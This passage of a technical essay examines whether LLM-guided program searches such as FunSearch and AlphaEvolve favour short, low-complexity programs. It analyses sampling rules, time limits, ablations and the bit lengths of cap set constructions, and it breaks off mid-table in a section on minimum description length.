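FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't compute Kt, but their evaluators impose a time limit, which has nearly the same effect. Georgiev and colleagues put the limit at about 20 minutes on one processor for FunSearch, while AlphaEvolve's evaluations can run for hours on many processors. In 100 seconds, a processor that performs a billion steps a second completes 10^11 steps, slightly less than 2^37. If it could test one graph per step, it could test all 2^36 graphs on nine points in that time. Testing all graphs on ten points would take about 350 times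 the 100 seconds, and 50 points would be infeasible.

A time limit is less precise than Kt, because a program that takes 99 seconds does as well as one that takes one second. But that difference in running time adds less than seven bits under Kt, which is less than one character of code, so little is lost by using a time limit. The FunSearch hypothesis makes more sense if "low Kolmogorov complexity" means that a short program prints the object within the evaluator's time limit. That definition excludes the seven-line cap set program for n = 8.

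The limit still allows cleverer kinds of search, and AlphaEvolve's search mode relies on this. Georgiev and colleagues introduced it because ordinary methods test far more candidates and are hard to beat when candidates can be scored quickly. Each evolved program is a search heuristic that runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. A single slow call to the model can thus start a computation that quickly examines millions of candidates.

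A new heuristic starts from the best construction found so far and has to improve it. Georgiev and colleagues describe how broad exploration may succeed early in a run and problem-specific refinements may take over later. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised heuristics.

This makes the length of an evolved program a poor guide to the complexity of the object. The last heuristic in a chain may be short, but it produces the object only when it starts from the previous heuristic's output. A complete description would include every heuristic in the chain and the seeds of any random choices. When a run evolves direct constructions instead, the winning program produces the object by itself.

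The researchers chose search mode when they didn't care whether a construction was interpretable or worked for other sizes, and generalizer mode when they wanted a construction for every size. Heuristics are especially useful where the best solution has no simple description.

One such problem concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. For each t, the integral ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx measures the overlap between f and a mirrored copy of f shifted by t. The aim is to make the largest of these integrals as small as possible relative to the square of the integral of f. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives a ratio of π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was optimal. But functions made of ten flat steps do better, and numerical searches had reduced the ratio to 1.50992 before AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a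 description of an existing method for choosing a good direction in which to change the steps, and it evolved heuristics that reached 1.5032.

The resulting functions are highly irregular. The mathematician Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods and couldn't improve on them, and Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the irregularity may be the reason. The best known solutions to this problem do better than the elegant formula, so a preference for short direct constructions would have led the search away from them. A neat formula with a lower ratio may still exist, since the best proven lower bound is only 1.28.

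Search mode can also find objects with useful structure. Its programs are hard to interpret, but people can study the constructions the programs produce. One construction, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the researchers on the project.

### What a score can reveal

A short, fast program can still be very hard to find. In a preprint, Silva tries to measure this difficulty for searches that learn about a candidate only from its score. These searches include Levin search, simulated annealing, and evolutionary methods that change programs at random.

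Silva treats a program as a fixed structure with open fields, such as which operation to perform or which register (storage slot) to read. Each field has d possible values. A set of fields is coupled, relative to a baseline program, if changing only some of them never affects the score but some change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled set. A combination lock that opens only when all its dials are right has a coupling width equal to the number of dials, but the width would be one if each dial clicked when it was set correctly.

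The main theorem states that, in the worst case, a search by score must test a number of candidates on the order of

(d − 1)^κ / m

before it finds an improvement, where m is the number of ways to set the coupled fields that improve the score. The proof imagines an opponent who decides where the improvements are. Until a candidate differs from the baseline in all κ fields, its score is the same as the baseline's, so the search learns nothing. There are (d − 1)^κ candidates that differ in all of them, and the opponent can place the m improvements among those the search would try last. In Silva's system, a field that chooses an operation has 54 possible values. Five coupled fields with a single improvement would then require about 53⁵, or 418 million, tests.

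This is a worst case, and Silva also gives a family of problems with adjustable difficulty. The unknown part of the program is a string of binary choices, and the score rises each time another block of κ choices is right. With 20 choices, the best possible search needs an average of 11 tests for blocks of one, 63 for blocks of five, 1,024 for blocks of ten, and about 524,000 for a single block of 20. In the last case, a method that reads the target sequence instead of relying on scores can work out all the choices from the sequence's first term with a few arithmetic operations.

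Silva's second result, called a conservation law, covers searches that first rewrite the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. The number of bits needed to describe the rewriting plus the logarithm of the remaining work must be at least a fixed fraction of K(s), where s is the target sequence, apart from a small correction. With 54 operations, the fraction is 0.995. Each bit of knowledge put into the search can therefore at most halve the remaining work. With no such knowledge, the bound is close to the 2^ℓ factor in Levin search.

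The law holds only if the score records just whether a candidate reproduces the whole target. Exactly one program must do so, and it must be as complex as the space being searched. The rewriting must also preserve the scores and the coupling. Cap sets fail the first two conditions, because their score counts vectors and relabelling the coordinates turns one best set into others. The law therefore gives no numerical prediction for FunSearch.

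The preprint also reports experiments with OMNIS, Silva's program-search engine. It had ten minutes to find a program for each of 3,914 sequences, taken from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, step counts of Collatz-type maps, and cellular automata, which are simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. Silva counted a program as a success if it was shorter than the terms used to find it and if a weighted vote between it and other programs that fitted those terms predicted a block of later ones. OMNIS succeeded on 2,383 sequences, or 61%. But many of the sequences were duplicates, and the successes covered only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%. One success was the centre column of the automaton Rule 30, which looks chaotic but has a program of 74.5 bits.

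These results are weak evidence for the theorem. Successful searches finished before the ten-minute limit, most failures reached it, and only six failures fell in between. Silva notes that exponential growth in running time would produce such a gap, but that the engine's internal deadlines also affect the timings. Program lengths ranged over 110 bits, while running times spanned fewer than six doublings, so the experiments couldn't show whether each extra bit doubles the running time. Silva discloses that the AI model Claude helped to develop and check the proofs.

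The definition of coupling width is useful even without the conservation law for hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. If the only improvement requires several changes at once, a hill-climber that makes one change at a time gets no guidance from the score, however short the target program is. A language model can make several related changes in one edit, and it chooses them with the problem and the earlier code in its prompt. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve therefore don't search by score alone, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

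Searches like AlphaEvolve still depend on scores that rise gradually. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best with a smooth score and sometimes struggles without one. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The search was faster and more successful when it scored arrangements by the distances between cylinders rather than by the number that touch. The distances change with every small movement, whereas the count stays the same until two cylinders meet.

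## Where real systems prefer short programs

Program length can affect a FunSearch run in several places. The database that picks examples for the prompt has an explicit rule favouring short programs. The language model writes some programs far more often than others, and the skeleton and resource limits exclude many others. Only the explicit rule compares the lengths of working programs, and its effect is small.

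### The sampling rule

FunSearch groups the programs in each island into clusters whose programs have identical scores on every input. To pick an example for the prompt, it chooses an island at random, then a cluster, favouring high scores, and then a program from that cluster, favouring short ones. Length therefore matters only between programs with equal scores, which is the comparison that defines compression bias.

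The released code for the last step is in DeepMind's *program_database.py* (2023), which also circulates in a copy adapted for a later project, CodePDE. In that copy, a program of length L gets the weight

exp(−(L − Lmin) / Lmax)

where Lmin and Lmax are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. The code divides the exponent by a "temperature" of 1, and a lower temperature would make the preference stronger. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list the same value among their settings. The fraction in the exponent is always less than 1, so the shortest program is never as much as e, or 2.72, times as likely as the longest.

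If a cluster has one program of 200 characters and one of 400, their weights are 1 and exp(−200/400) = 0.61, so FunSearch picks the shorter one 1.65 times as often. If coin tosses generated the programs, at eight bits per character, the longer one would need 1,600 more tosses, and the shorter one would be 2^1600 times as likely. In bits, FunSearch's preference for the shorter program is log₂ 1.65 = 0.72, and it can't exceed 1.44 for any difference in length. To match the coin tosses, FunSearch's temperature would have to be about 0.00045.

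In FunSearch, score affects selection much more than length does. A cluster with score s has weight exp(s/T), where T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, then resets to 0.1. If the score is the size of one cap set, one extra vector multiplies the weight by at least e^10, or about 22,000. A program with a new best score starts its own cluster, and until others match its score, FunSearch uses it whenever it picks that cluster, however long the program is.

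The developers once used the score to make a program more readable, and it became longer. They took a function that produced a complete admissible set in 12 dimensions and evolved it further, with a penalty of a millionth of a point for each vector that the function ranked above some member of the set but that the greedy procedure had to leave out. The original function had four conditions and the new one had nine. The length rule didn't prevent this, because the penalty gave the two functions different scores.

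A small advantage can still accumulate, since the programs in a prompt serve as models for new ones. Suppose that a cluster started with one program of 200 characters and one of 400, and that every new program had the same length and score as its example. The number of short programs would grow roughly as the number of long ones to the power 1.65, so there would be about 2,000 short programs when there were 100 long ones. But the language model can write functions longer than its examples. If it usually does, long programs will outnumber short ones, and the rule is too weak to correct for that. With one program of 200 characters and nine of 400, FunSearch would pick the short one 15% of the time, compared with 10% if it ignored length.

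The published functions suggest that the search only weakly favored short programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention that they removed unused lines from the functions before publishing them, but some redundant code remains. The function used to construct an admissible set of 43,596 vectors sets the variable `coeff` to 0 and never changes it, so the last line of its loop, which adds a multiple of `coeff` squared, always adds zero. The best bin packing heuristic for one group of benchmarks is a chain of 11 branches, and three consecutive branches return 0.98. Merging those three would shorten the program without changing its output.

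### The sign in the printed formula

The formula that Romera-Paredes and colleagues give in their manuscript would favour long programs if one took it literally. It defines ℓ as the negative of a program's length and makes the weight exp(ℓ̃), at temperature 1, where

ℓ̃ = (ℓ − min ℓ) / (max ℓ + 10⁻⁶)

For programs of 200 and 400 characters, ℓ is −200 and −400, so max ℓ is −200. The short program gets ℓ̃ = 200/(−200) = −1, and the long one gets 0. The long program would be e times as likely as the short one, although the formula is introduced with the claim that the method favours shorter programs. For programs of 100 and 400 characters, the ratio would be e³, or about 20.

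Romera-Paredes and colleagues kept the formula in the journal version, and the pseudocode in the supplement has the same sign. The denominator should contain the largest length instead of the largest negative length. With that change, the formula gives the same probabilities as the code, which matches the description in the text, so the formula is probably a misprint. However, DeepMind released a single-threaded version of FunSearch, and the published results came from a distributed system, so the release doesn't prove which sign those runs used.

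### Probability as a code length

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, can use these probabilities to encode a program with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, as long as the decoder has the same model. The model's probabilities therefore define a description length for every program.

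*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a sequence of 74 numbers in which some take far more bits to encode than others. The first number takes 11.8 bits because the model gives it a probability of only 0.00028. A later number that continues a run in steps of three takes 2.0 bits. The last number takes 0.04 bits because it completes a repeat of an earlier passage.

Long code can therefore take fewer bits to encode than short code if its tokens are more predictable. A 300-token program takes about 46 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 90%, while a 30-token program takes about 100 bits if each token has a probability of 10%. The model is about 2^54 times as likely to generate the longer program.

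FunSearch sampled from the language model at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At each step, it kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Apart from this cut, a program of ℓ bits has a probability of 2^(−ℓ), as it would with coin tosses, but the bits now measure its length in the model's own code. The preference for programs that are short in this code is much stronger than the sampling rule, because a difference of two bits changes the probability by a factor of four, which is more than the rule can change it. A million samples have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular text if its length in this code is 40 bits for every sample.

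How likely the model is to write a piece of code also depends on the prompt. Lines that repeat earlier functions in the prompt are very likely. Code that was unlikely at the start of a run can become very likely once it is part of a successful program. The model therefore often favours code that resembles the examples, whether or not it is short.

The coding theorem assumes a fixed universal language, but in FunSearch the "language" includes a model with billions of parameters and a prompt that keeps changing. The constant that relates this language to plain Python is far larger than the length of any evolved function, so FunSearch can generate a program often even if the program isn't short in Python.

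The measured length of even a single line depends on how it is encoded. Yoran and colleagues designed a small language for producing sequences, with an encoding that uses bits only for the choice of function and its arguments. The line `seq_2=range(110, 173, 3)` takes 24 bits in this encoding, but its 24 characters take 192 bits as plain text. FunSearch's sampling rule counts characters, so it also favors changes that don't affect structure, such as shorter variable names.

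### Do language models prefer simple sequences?

Experiments on sequences of numbers show that language models favour simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, generated sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it, and cut all sequences to 30 digits. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than a much smaller one did.

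The researchers also tested whether the preference exists before training. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of several versions of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated. The block averaged 98.36 symbols for random sequences. For sequences from the largest GPT-2 model, it averaged 98.00 symbols before training and 46.34 after.

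Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even untrained models prefer simple sequences. This preference is statistically clear but amounts to only about a third of a symbol, while training accounts for more than 50 symbols. Most of the preference therefore comes from the text the model trained on, which fits the view that models write regular code because people do. However, the experiments concern sequences that a model writes out directly, and preferring repetition in those may not lead a model to prefer short programs.

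### Can language models write short programs on request?

Yoran and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave language models a sequence and asked for the shortest Python program that prints it. Some sequences were 128-byte pieces of recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Others were outputs of random programs in the researchers' own small language, so each had a known program that produced it. The team also trained its own models, called SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic programs and their outputs.

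| Model | Correct on natural data | Correct on synthetic data | Program size on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B (Meta) | 7–36% | 33% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36–84% | 45% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% at most | 92.5% | 0.56 |

The size column covers only correct programs and compares their size with that of the gzipped sequence, so a value above 1 means that the gzipped sequence was smaller. The researchers gzipped the Python programs before measuring them, but measured SeqCoder's programs using the encoding for their small language. They attribute part of the poor result for Python to gzip, which isn't designed for short pieces of code.

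In a sample of 25 correct programs for each type of data from both Llama and GPT-4o, more than 95% of the programs for natural data simply repeated the input, sometimes in pieces that the program joined together, compared with 20% for synthetic data. Copying may have been close to the best option for the natural sequences, since gzip could only reduce 128-byte sequences of low-quality audio to 62% of their size. The synthetic sequences are better evidence because they follow clear patterns. GPT-4o still failed on more than half of them, and its correct programs were longer on average than gzip's output.

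The models date from 2024, so these percentages don't describe current models. But the SeqCoder results show how narrow a learned preference for short programs can be. SeqCoder learned its preference by training on one family of programs, and that preference was almost useless on natural data.

FunSearch also sets an easier task than working backwards from a fixed sequence to a program that prints it exactly. The language model can write any short function, and the evaluator scores the set that function produces, so the model doesn't have to identify the pattern in a good cap set before writing the code.

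### The skeleton and the limits

The priority function has a narrow task because the skeleton never gives it the set that the greedy procedure has built so far. In their supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues call it perhaps surprising that such functions produce good cap sets, and add that more complicated functions, which took the current set into account, did no better.

The evaluator stops a cap set program after 30 seconds or if it needs more than two gigabytes of memory. For n = 8, the skeleton calls the priority function 6,561 times, so each call must average less than five milliseconds. A function can't do much searching in that time. Other problems had limits between 90 and 900 seconds. These limits favour direct formulas over search, but they don't favour short formulas over long ones, because a formula of a thousand lines can run in a millisecond.

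A language model can also write only a limited amount in one reply. The supplement's list of settings doesn't include a maximum program length, but some solutions are far too large to write out. The developers' main example of an object with a short program is the largest admissible set that FunSearch found, which has 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, or 5.7 million digits.

Most of that saving comes from the skeleton FunSearch used, which assumes that the set is symmetric. Each vector consists of eight groups of three entries, and the skeleton builds the set from rows of eight symbols, one per group. It then adds every vector obtained by rotating the entries within the groups. All the vectors have 17 non-zero entries, and no two rows can have the same number of non-zero entries in every group. There are 2,472 ways to divide 17 non-zero entries among eight groups of three, so there are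 at most 2,472 rows, which would take fewer than 20,000 digits to write out. The evolved priority function, about 20 lines long, only has to replace this shorter list.

The set still has low complexity, because the skeleton and the function together are much shorter than the list. But people wrote the symmetry into the skeleton by hand, after noticing it in a function from an earlier run.

### What the ablations tested

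An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues carried out theirs on a symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions, whose full size is 3,003 vectors. They ran each version five times, for up to 2.5 million programs:

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | Nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One example per prompt | The model received one earlier function instead of two | 1 of 5 |
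| Less diversity | One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | Every prompt used only the starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The program had to return an ordered list of all candidate vectors | 0 of 5 |

None of these versions isolates the length rule. Removing evolution removes the rule, but also selection by score, so the search can't build on earlier programs. The rule alone could be removed simply by setting a very high program temperature, which makes all programs in a cluster equally likely to be chosen. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one run of this experiment with an open-source model costs $800 to $1,400. The effect could be hard to detect, though. With two successes in five runs, a small difference would be indistinguishable from chance, and only 4 of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem reached 512 vectors.

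The version without a skeleton performed much worse than the full system, even though it also searched over programs. A short program that returns an ordered list is as valid a description as a short priority function. Searching over programs therefore does not fully explain the result, and how the user posed the problem made a large difference.

Another experiment replaced the language model with random mutations, as in traditional genetic programming. The mutations inserted, deleted or changed arithmetic operations and common numerical functions in the code. The rest of the evolutionary pipeline stayed in place, presumably including the length rule. After more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set. Codey, the default language model, found the full set in two of five runs. StarCoder, an open-source model trained on code, never found it but produced sets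 large enough to improve on the earlier bound for cap sets.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the source of the programs matters more than the length rule. But it isn't a clean test of resemblance to human code, because the listed mutations couldn't add loops or conditions, and the function that produced the full set consists mostly of these. The researchers tuned the mutations to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had to add by hand. A language model supplies both a much larger set of possible changes and a preference for familiar ones, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

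The symmetric solutions could also reflect either a preference for short programs or a preference for code like that written by people. In 12 dimensions, three of five runs found a complete admissible set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete sets are. In the more readable of the two published functions, a loop over the 12 positions treats positions 0, 4 and 8 alike, and does the same within each of three other groups. Such a loop is both short and typical of human code.

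Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a program that tries to satisfy a list of yes-or-no constraints. The solver could handle sets in up to 11 dimensions with extra constraints that a mathematician worked out by hand. FunSearch reached 12 dimensions without assuming symmetry and 15 with it. The researchers attribute this partly to the search over programs and partly to the readable code that revealed the symmetry. They didn't report giving the solver the same symmetry, so the comparison at 15 dimensions doesn't show how much the search over programs contributed by itself.

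### From one function to whole files

FunSearch evolves only 10 to 20 lines partly because the skeleton holds the rest of the program. Its sampling rule would favor short programs even less on files of hundreds of lines, such as AlphaEvolve can evolve, because the rule measures length differences relative to the longest program. If lines are equally long, cutting 10 lines from a 20-line function multiplies its weight by 1.65, but cutting 10 lines from a 400-line file would multiply its weight by only 1.03. A stored table of a few lines would therefore barely change how often the search used such a file.

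The language model's bias toward short programs also changes if it returns edits instead of a whole program. FunSearch's model writes each function in full, so every line it keeps takes some bits to encode, even if copying makes that number small. With edits, unchanged lines take no bits. A useless line takes bits only when the model adds it, and removing it takes more bits for another edit, so a file can grow over many generations even if each edit is short.

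## The cap set programs, measured in bits

FunSearch's developers drew their hypothesis largely from their work on cap sets. They call the resulting programs concise but don't give their lengths in bits. Their paper includes enough code to calculate them. The programs for the largest sets are far shorter than the sets themselves, but some programs for smaller sets are longer than the sets they produce.

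### The records

FunSearch's 512-vector cap set in eight dimensions may not be the largest possible, since mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) still gives 512 as the best known lower bound.

A more fundamental question is how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If c_n is its size in n dimensions, the capacity C is the smallest number for which c_n never exceeds Cⁿ. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. The 512-vector set in eight dimensions gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the earlier bound of 2.2180.

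The better bounds come from admissible sets. An admissible set A(n, w) consists of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, that satisfy two rules:

- Every vector has exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions.
- For any three vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

The set can have at most as many elements as there are ways to choose w positions out of n. A set that reaches this limit is called full-size and is written I(n, w).

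Each vector in an admissible set is a template for many vectors in a much larger cap set. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. In one version, a block of 24 coordinates replaces each entry, with about 67 million possible blocks for a 0 and 157 million for a 1 or a 2. FunSearch's A(24, 17) then yields a cap set in 576 dimensions with about 3 × 10^199 vectors, a number whose 576th root is 2.2202.

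| Admissible set | Vectors | Limit | Bound on C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(11, 7) | 330 | 330 | 2.2180 | Fred Tyrrell, 2022 |
| I(12, 7) | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 | FunSearch |
| I(15, 10) | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2194 | FunSearch, assuming symmetry |
| A(24, 17) | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, assuming symmetry |
| A(27, 19) | 1,270,863 | 2,220,075 | 2.2203 | X-evolve, assuming symmetry |

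FunSearch's total improvement, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, was the largest in 20 years, but the best upper bound is still about 2.755.

In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) claims a bound above 2.2292. If the proof is correct, this improves on FunSearch's bound by 0.0090, about four times the improvement FunSearch made. Lu, an independent researcher, built the sets by a recursive mathematical construction, not by program search, although one of the building blocks comes from FunSearch's 512-vector set.

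### The 512-vector set

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes FunSearch as looking for "a smaller description" of a cap set instead of the set itself. For the 512-vector set, the description isn't obviously smaller.

A plain list has 512 × 8 = 4,096 entries. Each has three possible values and so takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which makes 6,492 bits in all. But a list also records an order, which a set doesn't have. If we number all the 512-element subsets of the 6,561 possible vectors, the number of any one of them takes only

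log₂ (6,561 choose 512) ≈ 2,587 bits

The evolved priority function has 503 characters without indentation and line breaks, or 4,024 bits at eight bits per character. This is shorter than the list but much longer than 2,587 bits. Python also needs line breaks and some indentation, which bring the function to about 600 characters, or 4,850 bits.

Plain text is a wasteful way to store Python, however. We could fix a table of 256 symbols in advance, with Python's keywords and operators, common function names, small numbers and numbered variables, so that each symbol takes eight bits. The function has about 220 symbols, such as `if`, `==` and `0.5`, so it would take about 1,760 bits. By the counting argument for short programs, fewer than one in 2^800 of the 512-vector subsets has a description that short.

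The function doesn't produce the set without the skeleton, though. A compact greedy skeleton takes four more lines:

```
from itertools import*
C=[]
for v in sorted(product(range(3),repeat=8),key=lambda v:-priority(v,8)):
 if all(any(sum(t)%3 for t in zip(u,v,w)) for u,w in combinations(C,2)):C+=[v]
```

| | Plain text, bits | Eight bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved function | 4,850 | 1,760 |
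| Compact skeleton | 1,440 | 680 |
| Together | 6,290 | 2,440 |

In plain text, the complete program is about as long as the list of vectors. In the symbol code, it is about 150 bits shorter than the set's 2,587-bit number. This margin is too small to mean much, because a slightly different table of symbols could remove it. The search also had more than one target, because changing coordinates by an invertible linear map and then shifting every vector turns a cap set into another of the same size. There are about 2^113 such changes, so up to 113 of the 2,587 bits may only distinguish between equivalent sets.

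The skeleton contains the definition of a cap set, which can also be used to shorten a list of the vectors. Someone who knows the definition can skip every vector that the earlier ones exclude, which makes the list shorter than 2,587 bits. The user wrote the skeleton before the search began, which is a reason to leave its length out of the program's total, but then the list could use the definition without counting it either. For this set, whether the program is shorter than the list depends on the code used and on whether the skeleton's length is counted for each.

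The result is clearer in nine dimensions, where Romera-Paredes and colleagues print a function that produces a cap set of 1,082 vectors. Identifying a set of that size by number takes about 6,040 bits. The function has 329 characters without indentation and line breaks, and a complete program with the compact skeleton takes only about 4,400 bits in plain text. The variables skip from `s_1` to `s_3`, presumably because the researchers removed a line, so the evolved version may have been a little longer.

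### Rules behind the lists

The explicit construction that the researchers worked out by hand is better evidence that the 512-vector set is regular. They looked at the order in which the greedy procedure had added the vectors. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had five. They then used the reflections in the evolved code to find which vectors of each kind belonged to the set.

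The construction still contains two lists that look arbitrary. One gives the 24 supports (sets of positions for the non-zero entries) allowed for vectors with four non-zero entries. The other gives eight sets of positions for the zeros in vectors with five non-zero entries. Even if both lists were arbitrary, they would add little to the description length. Choosing 24 of the 70 possible supports takes 62 bits, and choosing eight of the 56 possible sets of zero positions takes 30 bits.

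The lists also follow rules that the paper doesn't state. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 7, the reflections compare positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. Positions 0 and 4 have no partners, but they can be treated as a fourth pair.

- Eight of the supports take one position from each pair and include an odd number of the positions 0, 1 and 2.
- The other 16 contain either 0 or 4, one complete pair (1 and 7, or 2 and 6), and one more position other than 0 and 4.
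- The zeros are either at 0, 4 and one of the positions 1, 2, 6 and 7, or at three of those four positions.

These rules generate exactly the printed lists. The set is therefore more regular than either the evolved function or the published construction suggests.

### The larger admissible sets

The program for A(24, 17) clearly compresses the set. A plain list of its 237,984 vectors takes 9.05 million bits. A more careful code, which records which of the 346,104 possible supports occur and then uses one bit per non-zero entry to mark it as a 1 or a 2, takes 4.36 million. Not counting comments and indentation, the evolved function has 505 characters and the skeleton about 2,500, so together they take roughly 24,000 bits, which is about 180 times shorter than the careful code.

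Most of this compression comes from the symmetry in the skeleton, which leaves at most 2,472 rows to specify. The number of non-zero entries in each group of three identifies a row, and each group that isn't all zeros leaves a choice between two patterns. Describing the rows takes at most 20,624 bits, with one bit for each possible row and one for each choice. This description is about 210 times shorter than the careful code, and the evolved function, at 4,040 bits, is five times shorter still.

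The same calculation for the smaller sets gives a different result:

| Admissible set | Rows, given the symmetry (bits) | Published function as plain text (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| I(12, 7) | 136 | 2,544 |
| I(15, 10) | 455 | 4,288 |
| A(21, 15) | 5,432 | 4,408 |
| A(24, 17) | 20,624 | 4,040 |

The functions stay about the same length as the sets grow, so they save bits only for the larger sets. The function for I(15, 10) is more than nine times as long as the list of rows it replaces. A symbol code would roughly halve the length of the functions, but this one would still be far longer than 455 bits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used I(15, 10) for their ablations, so those experiments tested the search on a problem where the winning program didn't compress the answer once the symmetry was known.

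I(12, 7) is a special case because FunSearch found it without being given the symmetry. Without the symmetry, the careful code takes 792 × 7 = 5,544 bits, more than twice the length of the 2,544-bit function. The 136-bit list became possible only after the researchers discovered the symmetry by reading the function.

### How much symmetry the search found

The function for I(12, 7) treats the positions within each of four groups of three alike, so rotating the entries within a group doesn't change a vector's priority. That alone doesn't make the set symmetric, since the greedy procedure could accept a vector and reject its rotated copy. The researchers checked the set and found that all such rotations leave it unchanged.

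All three runs that found a full I(12, 7) found a symmetric one. To support their estimate that fewer than 1% of full sets are symmetric, Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that if two vectors have a 1 and a 2 in the same position, swapping these entries keeps the set admissible. As worded, this isn't always true, because the swap can turn a permitted 0, 1, 2 in another triple into 0, 2, 2, which isn't permitted.

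A slightly different argument supports their figure. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in any one position preserves the rules, so the 12 positions give 2^12 = 4,096 versions of any full set, all of them different. If one version is symmetric under a given grouping of the positions, exactly 16 are, because the swaps must treat the three positions in each group alike. Those 16 are 1 in 256 of the versions, or 0.4%. At those odds, the chance that all three sets would be symmetric is about 1 in 17 million.

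FunSearch therefore didn't pick full sets at random. But this count only compares a set with relabelled copies of itself. A function that treats a 1 the same way wherever it occurs, as human-written code usually does, will tend to produce one of the 16 symmetric versions whether or not program length plays a role. To measure how strongly the search prefers regular objects, we would also need to know how many full sets have no symmetry in any version, which this count doesn't show.

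The larger sets provide no further evidence of such a preference, because the team had by then restricted the search to symmetric sets, as its own account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) confirms. These results do show that good solutions can be regular, which is a separate step in the argument.

Zhai and colleagues later reached 512 vectors in three of five runs without a rule favouring short programs. They dropped the rule because they found that current models write long code even when the examples in the prompt are short. In their system, the model marks parts of a program as adjustable, and a separate search tries combinations of settings.

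However, their prompt told the model to compute the score from relationships between `el[i]`, `el[-i]` and neighbouring entries, to steer it towards symmetry. The reflections in FunSearch's function are comparisons between `el[i]` and `el[-i]`. The models may also have seen that function during training. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) raises this problem for any model trained after FunSearch's publication. The result shows that a search can reach 512 without the length rule, but it doesn't show that the search would find the same regularity unaided.

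### Davis's objection

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) rejects the appeal to Kolmogorov complexity as a "red herring". He estimates that a brute-force program would take about 40 lines of Matlab, or roughly 2,000 bits, which is not much longer than FunSearch's code. He argues that if FunSearch really looked for low Kolmogorov complexity, it would produce something like this program, which nobody would want.

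The numbers support Davis's argument more strongly than he claimed. The seven-line brute-force program in the discussion of running time has 205 characters without indentation, or 1,640 bits. It is less than half as long as the evolved priority function and doesn't need a skeleton.

The best reply to this objection is that the evaluator's time limit keeps brute-force programs out of the population. The objection does not refute the hypothesis if, as suggested earlier, the hypothesis covers only short programs that finish within the limit.

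The time limit doesn't address Davis's other objections. He finds it plausible that the language model tends to write concise code, perhaps because it imitates its training data, but he knows of no evidence for this beyond that argument. The symmetric I(12, 7) sets are some evidence of a bias towards regular code, but they don't show that the model tends to write short code. FunSearch's explicit length rule is weak.

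Davis also doubts that a preference for short code would explain much of FunSearch's success, and the I(15, 10) result supports him. The function that found the full set is far longer than the rows it generates, so the search can't have succeeded there by compressing them. Many different functions may rank the rows well enough, which would make the set easier to find even if none of the functions is short. The quality of the model's suggestions also mattered. According to figures Davis obtained from Pawan Kumar, one of the developers, the best run started 1,161 vectors short of the full set. It was 468 short after only 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548, and complete after 1,732,100. Random mutations needed more than a million programs to come within 800 vectors of the full set.

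## When a short program should work on new cases

A bin packing heuristic has to work on items it was not scored on. Statistical theory gives a reason to expect short programs to do well on such items, and puts a limit on their error rate. But the limit holds only under conditions that program search often fails to meet.

### Rules, stored answers and exceptions

In symbols, minimum description length means choosing the model H of some data D that minimises

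L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the length of the model in bits, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to recover the data from the model, mostly by correcting its mistakes. Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978.

Suppose a function takes a whole number x and returns 0 or 1, starting like this:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
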